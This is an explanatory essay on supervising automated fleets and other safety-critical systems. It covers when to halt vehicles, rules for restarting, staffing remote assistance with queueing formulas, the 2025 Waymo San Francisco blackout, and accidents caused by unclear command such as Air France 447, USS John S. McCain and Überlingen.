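Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the control room's alarm software froze. It gave no sign of this, so the operators took the silence to mean the grid was healthy. Within 40 minutes, two of the servers that ran the software failed. An automatic message alerted the company's computer staff, who restarted a server and saw that its programs were running again. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked, and the alarms were still frozen.

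Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three high-voltage lines touched trees and shut down, each pushing more current onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring companies telephoned with signs of trouble, but the operators' own screens did not confirm them. The US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout concluded that by about 3:46 p.m., the operators could perhaps have prevented it only by cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody cut off that demand, and another major line failed just before 4:06 p.m. The failures then spread within minutes, and about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power.

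Grid operators sometimes deliberately cut power to some customers to prevent a wider blackout, which is called load shedding. Operators find this unpleasant because they are turning off lights, lifts and traffic signals that still have power. If the cut succeeds, the wider blackout never happens and customers see only the cut. An operator may reasonably fear that managers, politicians and courts will judge the cut without believing that it prevented a disaster.

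Standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) require each transmission operator, a company that runs part of the grid, to keep its area reliable by acting itself or instructing others to act. Its emergency plans must include load shedding that its staff can carry out in time. To protect the staff who do this, the task force asked lawmakers to shield operators from lawsuits if they shed load under approved guidelines, and wanted regulators to affirm publicly that doing so is not a sign of failure by the operator.

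The task force proposed protecting operators who followed the guidelines, whatever the outcome. This is the right test for any supervisor. But a task force can only recommend a law, so an employer should promise the same protection in writing and check how far local law protects the individual.

The first problem for FirstEnergy's operators was that they did not know their alarms had failed, and even full legal protection would not have fixed that. A company should therefore require regular confirmation that its alarm system is working. When that confirmation is missing, the supervisor should have the authority to call in more staff and run operations more cautiously, even if nothing else seems wrong.

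### When a stop pays

Suppose halting all 300 vans costs 20,000 euros in late parcels and overtime, and prevents a loss of 5 million euros if the suspected failure is real. Halting them is worthwhile when the probability of failure multiplied by the loss exceeds the cost of the halt. Here, that means a probability above 0.4 per cent (20,000 divided by 5 million). A supervisor who thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance of failure should therefore stop the vans.

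The calculation shows how little certainty may be enough to justify a stop. But it assumes that stopping is safe, that a stop prevents the whole loss and that every needless stop costs the same.

Stopping a van across a tram line or in front of a hospital can cause an accident or delay an ambulance. If a halt of the whole fleet has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a 5 million euro accident, that risk adds 50,000 euros to the halt's expected cost and raises the threshold from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent. If the same halt would prevent only half of the suspected loss, the threshold doubles to 2.8 per cent. The calculation is no use for an aircraft in flight, because the crew cannot simply stop.

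Needless stops also add up. At a threshold of 0.4 per cent, 249 of every 250 stops are needless, and the 250 stops together cost as much as the one loss they prevent. A supervisor who stops the fleet twice a week on a 1 per cent suspicion spends about 2 million euros a year to avoid roughly one loss of 5 million. On these figures the stops save more than they cost, but customers will leave, the city may withdraw its permission, and her colleagues will start to treat her stops as false alarms.

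The best remedy is to let the supervisor halt only part of the fleet. Halting all 300 vans costs 20,000 euros, or about 67 euros per van. If she suspects a problem with only twelve vans near one bus stop, halting those costs about 800 euros. She could do that about 25 times for the cost of halting the whole fleet once.

She may also be able to check before she stops anything. Suppose that the 5 million euro loss builds up evenly over 50 minutes, and that a five-minute check would settle whether the failure is real. If it is real, 500,000 euros of damage occurs during the check. Checking first costs less on average if the probability of failure is below about 3.8 per cent. Above that, she should stop the vans at once. If the whole loss could come in a single collision, waiting five minutes is much harder to defend.

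Nobody can tell in the middle of a night shift whether a suspicion has a 1 per cent or a 4 per cent chance of being right. The company should do these sums beforehand with its own figures and turn the results into signs that a supervisor can recognise, such as three vans making the same unexplained error within 15 minutes.

### Starting again

People usually have more time to think once a system has stopped, so the rules for restarting can be stricter than the rules for stopping. Section 14(3) of the regulation from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr applies after a driverless vehicle has reached its minimal risk condition. Before letting the vehicle continue, the technical supervisor must investigate what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary, and the result must be recorded.

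If a defect caused the stop, the technical supervisor must take over the driving manually until someone permanently repairs the defect. But if the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, it must leave the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored driving data.

The German rule prevents hurried restarts that repeat a failure, and it has an exception because a stopped vehicle can be a hazard. The rule suits a single vehicle better than a fleet. If a faulty update stops 120 vans and each investigation takes five minutes, one technical supervisor needs ten hours, even though all the vans have the same fault. The supervisor may use helpers, but section 14(3) requires the supervisor to investigate personally.

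After an earthquake forces a US nuclear plant to shut down, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to show the NRC, before restarting, that the features needed for safe operation have suffered no functional damage. This rule applies to plants that use the modern earthquake standards. An outside check like this is worth the delay when the damage may be hidden and the people who want to restart are losing money every hour, but it would be excessive for a minor stop, such as when an automated van needs a supervisor's guidance about a traffic cone.

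### Responsibility without power

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The term describes cases in which people hold an operator responsible for an accident although the operator had only limited control over what the system did. Blaming the operator protects the reputations of the system and the company behind it. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and the Air France airliner lost in 2009.

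On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the automated driving system. The NTSB found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly.

With 1.2 seconds left, the system detected that the car was about to hit her. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such a situation, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber's setup also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Some months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

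Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The operator in the Tempe crash had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and full authority to use them, so the crash is a poor example of responsibility without power. The NTSB found that her mobile phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. These findings weaken the claim that she merely took the blame for a machine.

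Uber could have predicted that a person alone at night, watching a car that usually drove itself, would stop paying attention. Bainbridge had described the limits of such monitoring 35 years earlier. The contributing causes listed by the NTSB included Uber's weak supervision of its operators and its failure to guard against their complacency. The supervisor was at fault for looking at her phone, but Uber was also at fault for relying on her alone. Elish's idea is most useful as a warning against ending an inquiry once it has found the supervisor's fault.

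Before any accident happens, an employer can list everything it would blame the supervisor for. Beside each item, it should write down the power, information and time she would have available to prevent it. If any of these is missing, the employer must supply it or give the responsibility to someone else.

### An authority statement for the van fleet

The van company's statement fits on one page. The accountable manager signs it, and a copy hangs beside the supervisor's desk. The company estimated the sums and times itself and will revise them with experience.

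*Authority of the shift supervisor*

1. The supervisor named on the rota holds these powers from the moment she accepts the handover until her successor does. If the depot manager takes command of a large incident, the supervisor keeps the power to stop vans.
2. She may stop one van, a district or the whole fleet if she reasonably suspects danger. She needs nobody's permission. She must stop the vans concerned if one of them injures someone, if three make the same unexplained error within 15 minutes, or if she can no longer see where they are. Where time allows, she first sends them clear of tram lines and hospital entrances.
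3. She may change a van's route or refuse a manoeuvre that it proposes. If the software has blocked a movement for safety reasons, she may allow it only for that van, for up to an hour and with the engineer's agreement.
4. In an emergency that requires immediate action, she may depart from any company rule if no permitted action would work as well. This does not allow her to break the law.
5. She may call in any off-duty employee on the emergency list and spend up to 10,000 euros per incident. Above that, she asks the accountable manager. If he does not answer within ten minutes, she may spend up to 50,000 euros.
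6. Anyone in the control room may call the emergency services. The supervisor may also contact the city, the tram company and the software supplier directly.
7. She may release a van that stopped only to ask a question. After a fault or a fleet-wide stop, the engineer must first find and record the cause, and both of them must agree to the restart. Ten vans go first, and the others wait half an hour. The depot manager may delay a restart but may not order one against either of them. In Germany, the technical supervisor investigates and decides when a van may continue.
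8. She informs the depot manager within ten minutes of stopping the fleet and writes a one-page report by the end of her next shift.
9. The company will not punish her for an honest stop that proves needless, and it will judge her decision by what she could have known at the time. This protection does not cover falsifying a record or ignoring a danger that she had recognised.
10. Once a quarter, on a night that she does not know in advance, the accountable manager asks her to stop an empty test van and then to reach everyone named on this page. If either takes too long, the company corrects the equipment or the list before the next night shift.

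## How many systems one supervisor can handle

The van company has four remote assistants on each shift, one for every 75 vans. That is enough on a normal day, but not when a blackout knocks out the traffic signals and every van in the area requests help within the same few minutes.

### Calculating the workload

The request rate is how often the systems ask for help. The handling time is how long a person needs for one request, including the time to look at the scene and understand it. Together they give the workload, which is the average number of people that the requests keep busy:

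*workload = requests per hour × hours per request*

If each van sends a help request once every five hours, 300 vans send 60 requests an hour. Each request takes two minutes to handle, so the workload is two hours of work every hour.

Two assistants would not be enough, because requests arrive irregularly and two people with no spare time could never clear a queue. Engineers estimate the waiting with a formula that the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang devised for telephone exchanges. With four assistants and a workload of 2, the chance that a request has to wait is:

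*(2⁴/4! × 4/(4 − 2)) ÷ (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! × 4/(4 − 2)) = 1.33 ÷ 7.67 = 0.17*

Four assistants can handle 120 requests an hour. If 60 arrive, about 17 per cent have to wait. Dividing 0.17 by the spare capacity of 60 requests an hour gives a mean wait of about 10 seconds across all requests, including those answered at once. The requests that have to wait do so for a minute on average.

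The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that most handling times are short and a few are long, that any assistant can handle any request, and that requests are handled in order of arrival. It assumes that assistants take no breaks and do no other work, so the shift supervisor is not one of the four assistants.

Suppose a blackout raises the rate to 2 requests per van per hour. The company then receives 600 requests an hour but can handle only 120, so the backlog grows by 480 an hour. The workload is now 20, so the company needs more than 20 assistants to keep up.

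| Assistants on duty | Normal day, 60 requests an hour | Blackout, 600 requests an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44 per cent wait, mean wait 53 seconds | Backlog grows by 510 an hour |
| 4 | 17 per cent wait, mean wait 10 seconds | Backlog grows by 480 an hour |
| 21 | Almost none wait | 76 per cent wait, mean wait 91 seconds |
| 24 | Almost none wait | 30 per cent wait, mean wait 9 seconds |

The backlog's growth soon slows, because a van that is waiting for an answer sends no more requests. After half an hour, about 150 vans would be stopped, and the last in the queue would wait another 75 minutes. The backlog would eventually level off with about 240 vans stuck and 60 moving. It could be worse if the blackout also makes each scene harder to judge. If the handling time rises to three minutes, the workload goes from 20 to 30.

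### Experiments with several robots

Robotics researchers use a similar calculation to find fan-out, the number of robots one person can control. In *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues divide the time a robot can work acceptably on its own by the time a person must then spend on it, and add one. A van that runs for five hours and then needs two minutes of attention has a fan-out of 151. In the blackout, it runs for only 30 minutes between requests, so its fan-out falls to 16.

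These figures are upper limits. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) accounted for the time that drones spend waiting for a person to notice them, work out what is happening and finish with other drones. This lowered the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. When operators only had to deal with exceptions, the drop was still 36 per cent.

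Experiments with people have found very different limits. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Their performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16.

In *How Search and Its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (2009), Wang, Lewis and colleagues had people steer 4, 8 or 12 simulated rescue robots and look for victims through the robots' cameras. Performance improved from 4 to 8 robots and got worse from 8 to 12.

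At the other extreme, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied a military field exercise in which one commander deployed about a hundred ground and air robots. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but the missions succeeded. The commander could give one order to a whole group of robots, while the people in the rescue experiment had to steer each robot individually.

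An employer therefore cannot use a ratio from another industry, or even from another company whose vehicles send help requests more often. It has to measure its own request rate and handling time, including on bad days.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic signals. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer.

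In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, it saw no notable problems. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal, and the remote assistants fell behind. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

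During power outages in San Francisco, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about a car that was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes five such messages in three hours. At 8:24 p.m., nine minutes after the text about the fire engine, Mawakana replied that the locations were clear. She said her staff had cleared them before seven and had said they would tell him, and she apologised for the "disconnect".

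The city's dispatchers also had trouble getting help by telephone. They called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, according to the California State Assembly briefing, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. A passenger stuck in a car told Transport Topics that he gave up on the customer support line after about three minutes and got out to walk.

The local transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

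Waymo's fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. The company said that traffic jams, other drivers and routine road conditions caused some of them, and that the car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of the stops. People had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. But it also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area, so it probably mistook stops for vehicles.

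Three days after the blackout, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and blamed the delays on a concentrated spike in confirmation requests. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives another cause, a mobile network failure that cut the cars off from the company. Waymo's answer to the commission about the stops does not mention this failure. The cause matters because extra assistants can shorten a queue of requests but cannot answer a car that has no connection.

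Waymo's account fits the calculation for the vans. A check that normally delays a car by a few seconds became the bottleneck for the whole area, and 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. If the van company waited that long in its own blackout, about 200 of its 300 vans would be stopped.

### The 30-second rule

Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies with driverless vehicles on public roads to run a dedicated phone line for emergency services. Remote staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds. The same limit applies to the vehicle's voice link, which police officers and firefighters at the scene can use. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* confirms the date. A 2024 state law had already called for a dedicated line, so the rule is not simply a reaction to the blackout.

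The rule limits how long a caller waits for an answer, but the vehicle may still take much longer to move. A separate provision partly addresses this delay. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, local emergency officials can close an area to driverless vehicles, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes of the order.

A thirty-second limit is hard to meet in a crisis. Suppose the emergency services call the van company ten times an hour during the blackout, and each call takes three minutes. One person answering only these calls would miss the limit on nearly half of them, two people on about 8 per cent and three on about 1 per cent. If the company instead put these calls in the same queue as the vans' questions, a firefighter who rang ten minutes into the blackout would wait about half an hour.

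### What companies disclose

Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for a real fleet because they do not know how often the vehicles request help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often this happens, and all refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

The companies were not much more open about staffing. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) names the driverless-truck company's two remote assistance sites but gives no staff numbers. Tesla's letter to Markey likewise names its centres in Austin and Palo Alto but not how many people work there. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Someone driving one car cannot help another, so Tesla's ratio of cars to staff may matter more than that of a company whose staff only give advice.

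Waymo disclosed the most. In its letter of 17 February, it told Markey that about 70 remote assistance agents were "on duty worldwide" at any given time, for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. To keep 70 people on duty day and night, with each working 40 hours a week, a company would need to employ about 300, before allowing for holidays and illness.

Dividing 3,000 vehicles among 70 people gives about 43 each, but Waymo withheld its actual ratio as confidential. Some of the vehicles are parked or charging at any moment, and the agents answer requests from the whole fleet instead of each watching a group of cars. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers. But Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) includes in the 70 the Event Response Team, who handle collisions, talk to the police and arrange towing, so some of them may be busy for much longer than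 a few seconds. The figure dates from two months after the blackout.

Sharing staff between cities makes a local surge in requests easier to absorb, because request rates in the other cities stay the same. But the surge can still occupy most of the shared staff. At the request rate and handling time invented for the van company's blackout, the 829 cars in San Francisco would have kept 55 of the 70 people busy, leaving 15 for all the other cities.

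A limit on how long vehicles may wait for help, like California's limit for emergency calls, is closer to what the public needs than a legal minimum ratio of operators to vehicles. A ratio would be easy to inspect, but it would force a company to overstaff on most days and could still leave too few people for a blackout if each request took long enough. According to the website Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since relaxed this rule.

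### Remedies for a surge

**Reserve staff** add capacity, but they have to log in quickly. If 20 more assistants logged in half an hour after the van company's blackout began, they would find 150 vans waiting and need almost another half hour to clear them. Paying 20 people to wait for a rare event is expensive. The company can instead qualify office staff and drivers as assistants and let them log in from wherever they are, as long as they stay in practice.

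Missy Cummings, who did some of the research on drones and missiles, told the Cyprus Mail (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026) that the US government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Such a rule would stop companies from saving money by going without a backup they hope never to use.

**Triage** means answering the most urgent requests first. It can prevent much of the harm, though it does not reduce the workload. If a tenth of the 600 requests come from vans blocking a tram line, an ambulance or a junction, four assistants could reach those in about a minute on average, but the other vans would wait far longer.

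The supervisor needs a map of the whole fleet, because one vehicle's camera does not always show how urgently it needs help. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so the company might have to free particular cars first. Waymo told the city's elected councillors that it was creating its own triage system.

Automatic parking makes a long wait for a remote assistant less harmful. Aurora says its trucks pull safely off the road if no assistant responds. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo ordered its fleet to park during the blackout and then brought the cars back in waves. Parking works well on a street with free kerb space but does little for a vehicle that has already stopped in a junction with traffic all around it, so vehicles should park before the streets fill up.

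A company can also program its vehicles to request help less often. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests about dark traffic signals. This may be the cheapest remedy, since it lowers the request rate. But it also removes a human check when junctions are most chaotic, so the company should first test whether the cars cross them safely without it.

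**A smaller fleet** sends fewer requests, but the cut has to be deep. At the blackout rate, halving the van fleet to 150 would still leave 300 requests an hour, and the four assistants can handle only 120. They could give only 30 vans the service that 300 get on a normal day. Running 30 vans all year would ruin the business, so cutting the fleet makes more sense as a temporary measure.

California's regulator can now order a company to reduce its fleet, operating area or hours. Before the new rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in 2023 it had to persuade the robotaxi company Cruise to halve its fleet.

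**Withdrawing vehicles before a forecast event** avoids the surge, and the company loses only the business of those hours. Blackouts usually come without warning, but many other causes can be forecast. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo vehicles got stuck in traffic after the Independence Day fireworks. Some ran out of power and needed towing.

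The company knew the date of the fireworks and could at least have charged its cars beforehand and kept them out of the area. Heavy rain is harder to predict street by street. When rain flooded parts of San Francisco in November 2026, several Waymo cars stalled there, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

The van company combines several of these remedies. An alarm sounds when ten requests are waiting. According to Erlang's formula, the queue is that long less than 0.02 per cent of the time on a normal day, but in the blackout it would reach ten in little more than a minute. Waymo has added a similar alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals.

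When the alarm sounds, the supervisor checks whether the vans are waiting for the same reason. If they are, she stops new deliveries in the affected district and orders every van that can still move to park clear of junctions. The four assistants deal with blocked tram lines and emergency routes first. Three trained office workers take over the emergency telephone line, and the reserve logs in. If the backlog is still growing after five minutes, she withdraws the rest of the fleet without waiting to learn how long the blackout will last.

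## How unclear command makes a failure worse

In a large incident, the van company's depot manager takes over from the former driver. For a few minutes, both are in the control room. If the former driver tells the remote assistants to clear the tram lines and the depot manager tells them to bring vans back to the depot, the assistants must guess whose order to follow while the queue grows.

The person in command decides what everyone should do, and the person in control operates the equipment. In a failure, everyone needs to know who is doing each job, and there are four common ways to lose track. A commander may leave without clearly putting anyone else in charge. Control may move to another desk without the people at either desk noticing. A person and a machine may give opposite orders. Two people may each have a good claim to command.

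Each of these contributed to a well-documented accident, but none was the only cause. In two of the four accidents, clear command might not have changed the outcome.

### Nobody clearly in charge: Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The Airbus A330 carried a captain and two co-pilots so they could take turns resting. While the captain slept, one co-pilot had to act as relief captain and make the operational decisions.

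BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes how the captain arranged his relief. He asked the co-pilot in the right-hand seat whether he held the necessary licence, which suggests that the captain had not thought about his relief until then. He then woke the other co-pilot, who took the left-hand seat. The captain never told the two of them together who was in charge.

The pilot on the right was, by implication, the relief captain, and he had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. The pilot on the left had 4,479 hours and a management job at the airline's operations centre. The beliefs in this timeline are partly guesswork, because the investigators had to infer them from voices and control movements.

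| Time (UTC) | What happened | What the pilots probably believed |
|---|---|---|
| About 2:02 | The captain left the cockpit as the aircraft approached a belt of tropical storms. He gave no instructions for crossing it. | The captain thought the weather was normal. The right-hand pilot was worried about it and wanted to climb. |
| About 2:08 | The left-hand pilot suggested turning a little to the left, and the right-hand pilot did so. | Both treated the more experienced man as the leader. |
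| 2:10:05 | Ice crystals blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The right-hand pilot said "I have the controls" and raised the nose. | The disconnection surprised both of them. They soon saw that the speed readings had gone, but did not connect this with the procedure for it. |
| Before 2:10:50 | The left-hand pilot told his colleague several times to descend, then went back to looking for the fault. | He probably thought that his colleague was correcting the climb. |
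| 2:10:51 | The stall warning began to sound and continued for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. | The right-hand pilot may have thought they were flying too fast. The left-hand pilot was anxious for the captain to return. |
| 2:11:37 | The left-hand pilot took control. The right-hand pilot took it back almost at once, without saying so. | The BEA could not explain why he did this. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain came back. | He had missed the start of the problem, and the co-pilots told him that they had tried everything. |
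| About 2:13:47 | Both co-pilots moved their control sticks at once. The right-hand pilot said "go ahead you have the controls". | None of the three had recognised the stall. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board. | |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. On the A330, each pilot has a separate sidestick, and neither can easily see how the other is moving his. The left-hand pilot knew the aircraft was climbing but probably did not know how hard his colleague was pulling back. He told his colleague to go down but did not say how far to lower the nose.

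A pilot who knew he was in command might have given a precise target, or kept control after taking it at 2:11:37. But by then the aircraft had stalled, and within seconds it was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

Other causes mattered more. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or handling false speed readings there. At times, the guidance bars on their displays pointed upwards. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, so it started again when the right-hand pilot finally lowered the nose. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by pulling back.

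The investigators changed their view of the two co-pilots' teamwork. In 2011, they found that the two had not explicitly shared out tasks. In their final report a year later, they wrote that the tasks appeared well defined at first, with one pilot flying and the other dealing with the failure, but that the pilots' cooperation then broke down.

The BEA also found nothing in how information was passed on when the captain left that, if corrected, would have changed what followed. But it questioned the choice of the less experienced man as relief captain, and wrote that leadership moved to his colleague without any formal transfer of command. In a transfer of command, one person explicitly hands charge to another, with a briefing and an acknowledgement. The BEA recommended stricter criteria for relief captains.

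At about 2:08, two minutes before the failure, the co-pilot who was not formally in command began to make the decisions. An observer in the cockpit could have noticed this early sign of unclear command. Asking the co-pilots who was in charge might not have exposed the problem, because the BEA thinks that both of them probably knew.

### Control that moves unnoticed: USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain believed for three minutes that they had lost steering, although it was working the whole time. The ship turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died in the collision.

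The helmsman steered the destroyer from its control console, and the lee helmsman beside him could take over control of its speed. At about 4:36 a.m., the commanding officer had ordered the steering into backup manual mode. In this mode, any of several stations on the ship could take over the steering without the agreement of the station that had it.

At 5:19, according to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the commanding officer noticed that the helmsman was having trouble keeping the ship on course while also adjusting its speed. He ordered the lee helmsman to take over speed control and believed nothing else would change.

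About 20 seconds before 5:21, the steering moved to the lee helmsman's station as well. It is still unclear who moved it. According to Soule, who analysed the official findings, both the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate of the watch said they were transferring only the engine thrust. The investigators thought someone had probably used the lee helmsman's station to take the steering.

The helmsman had been holding the rudder one to four degrees to the right to stay on course. Transferring steering to the lee helmsman centred the rudder, and the ship began to turn left. The helmsman's wheel now did nothing, so at about 5:21 he reported a loss of steering. The lee helmsman did not know that he had the steering. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, points out that nobody on the bridge checked the helmsman's report.

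The commanding officer ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots and then to 5. The lee helmsman thought he was slowing both propellers, but the transfer had uncoupled the two throttles, so he slowed only the left propeller. The right propeller stayed at its old speed for another 68 seconds, which turned the ship further left.

Sailors at an emergency steering station near the stern then took control twice within 17 seconds. While testing the steering, they turned the rudder 33 degrees to the left.

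The tanker's master saw the destroyer close in and thought it was crossing ahead of him on purpose. He remarked sarcastically on its crossing in the middle of a channel, and expected it to get past because warships are fast. The tanker struck the destroyer's side just before 5:24.

Unclear control contributed more here than in the other three accidents. The problem was a false belief about which console had the steering, not a broken machine. The NTSB concluded, in findings reprinted by PassageMaker, that pressing the console's emergency override button would have restored the steering and probably prevented the collision. Professional Mariner reports that the crew thought this button would send the steering to the stern.

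The crew's training helps explain the mistake. Several of the sailors controlling the steering were on loan from another ship with a significantly different system, and nobody had trained them on this one. Soule adds that the Navy's qualification standard did not require sailors to demonstrate a transfer of control between stations. A sailor could therefore have a complete training record without ever doing the task that went wrong that morning.

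The investigators also found that the crew were very tired, that the touch-screen design made errors more likely, and that the written procedures did not explain how to transfer control. The ship was not broadcasting its identity and position to other vessels.

The official accounts differ on who was to blame. The US Navy attributed the collision mainly to complacency, over-confidence and a failure to follow procedures. It criticised the commanding officer for ignoring advice to call a more qualified team to the bridge before entering the strait. That team was due at 6:00, but the ship entered the strait at 5:20.

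The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* identifies the probable cause as the Navy's weak oversight, which led to poor training and procedures. This suggests retraining the fleet, rather than replacing a captain as the Navy's explanation suggests. Both explanations can be true, but the NTSB's is more convincing because a more careful captain would still have had a crew who did not understand the console.

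The accounts also disagree about the tanker. The Navy wrote that neither ship tried to reach the other by radio, but the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau found a call from the tanker's master on his ship's recorder at about 5:21. The Bureau thought he should also have given a warning signal, but the NTSB concluded that he could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time to avoid the collision.

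Before the helmsman lost the steering, an observer could have noticed that the captain had ordered a change of control close to other ships and that nobody had said aloud who now had the steering and who had the speed. After the loss was reported, someone could still have caught the problem just by looking at the next screen.

### A person and a machine disagree: Überlingen

Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft by radio. If two aircraft get too close, their systems coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The air traffic controller has no part in this.

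On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying many schoolchildren and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet above Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute.

| Time (UTC, two hours behind local time) | What happened | What the people involved probably believed |
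|---|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. | The controller thought that this would separate the aircraft. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev had already begun to descend. | On the Tupolev, the co-pilot said "It says climb". The instructor in the front right-hand seat trusted the controller and replied "He is guiding us down". |
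| 21:35:03 | The controller had heard no reply and repeated his order. The Tupolev's crew acknowledged it. | The controller thought that he had solved the problem and turned to another aircraft. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reported that they were descending on a TCAS order. | They may have assumed that the controller now knew, but he did not take in the message. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster. | Its crew were still following the controller. |
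| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board. | |

The Tupolev's co-pilot sat behind the others and had no official duties on that flight. He pointed out that the controller's order contradicted TCAS, but he had no authority to settle the matter. The aviation journalist David Learmount suggests that the controller's repeated order may have confirmed the crew's decision to descend. The controller repeated it because he had heard no answer, and he could not see on his screen what instructions TCAS had given either crew.

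The aircraft were already on course to collide before the crews received conflicting orders. The controller noticed the danger late because he was covering two workstations while his only colleague rested. Technicians had taken his visual conflict warning out of service for maintenance, and his main telephone line was down. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment and tried to phone him but could not get through.

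Either order could have prevented the collision on its own, but the disagreement between them removed both remaining chances of escape. The BFU concluded that the collision would not have happened if both crews had followed TCAS. If TCAS had issued no instruction and the Boeing had remained at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would probably have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

People disagreed about which order the Tupolev's crew should have followed, and the documents of the time supported both answers. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a guide to TCAS for pilots described the system as a "back-up" to the controllers, which pilots could reasonably take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority. Even so, the BFU listed the crew's continued descent among the causes. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* notes that only the Boeing's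 crew escaped blame.

The same conflict had already occurred in Japan. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller meant to tell one Japan Airlines jet to descend but called another, a Boeing 747, by mistake. The 747 began to descend. TCAS then instructed it to climb, but its captain kept descending as the controller had told him. The other aircraft was also descending, as TCAS had instructed. The 747's captain saw it just in time and dived beneath it, and the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

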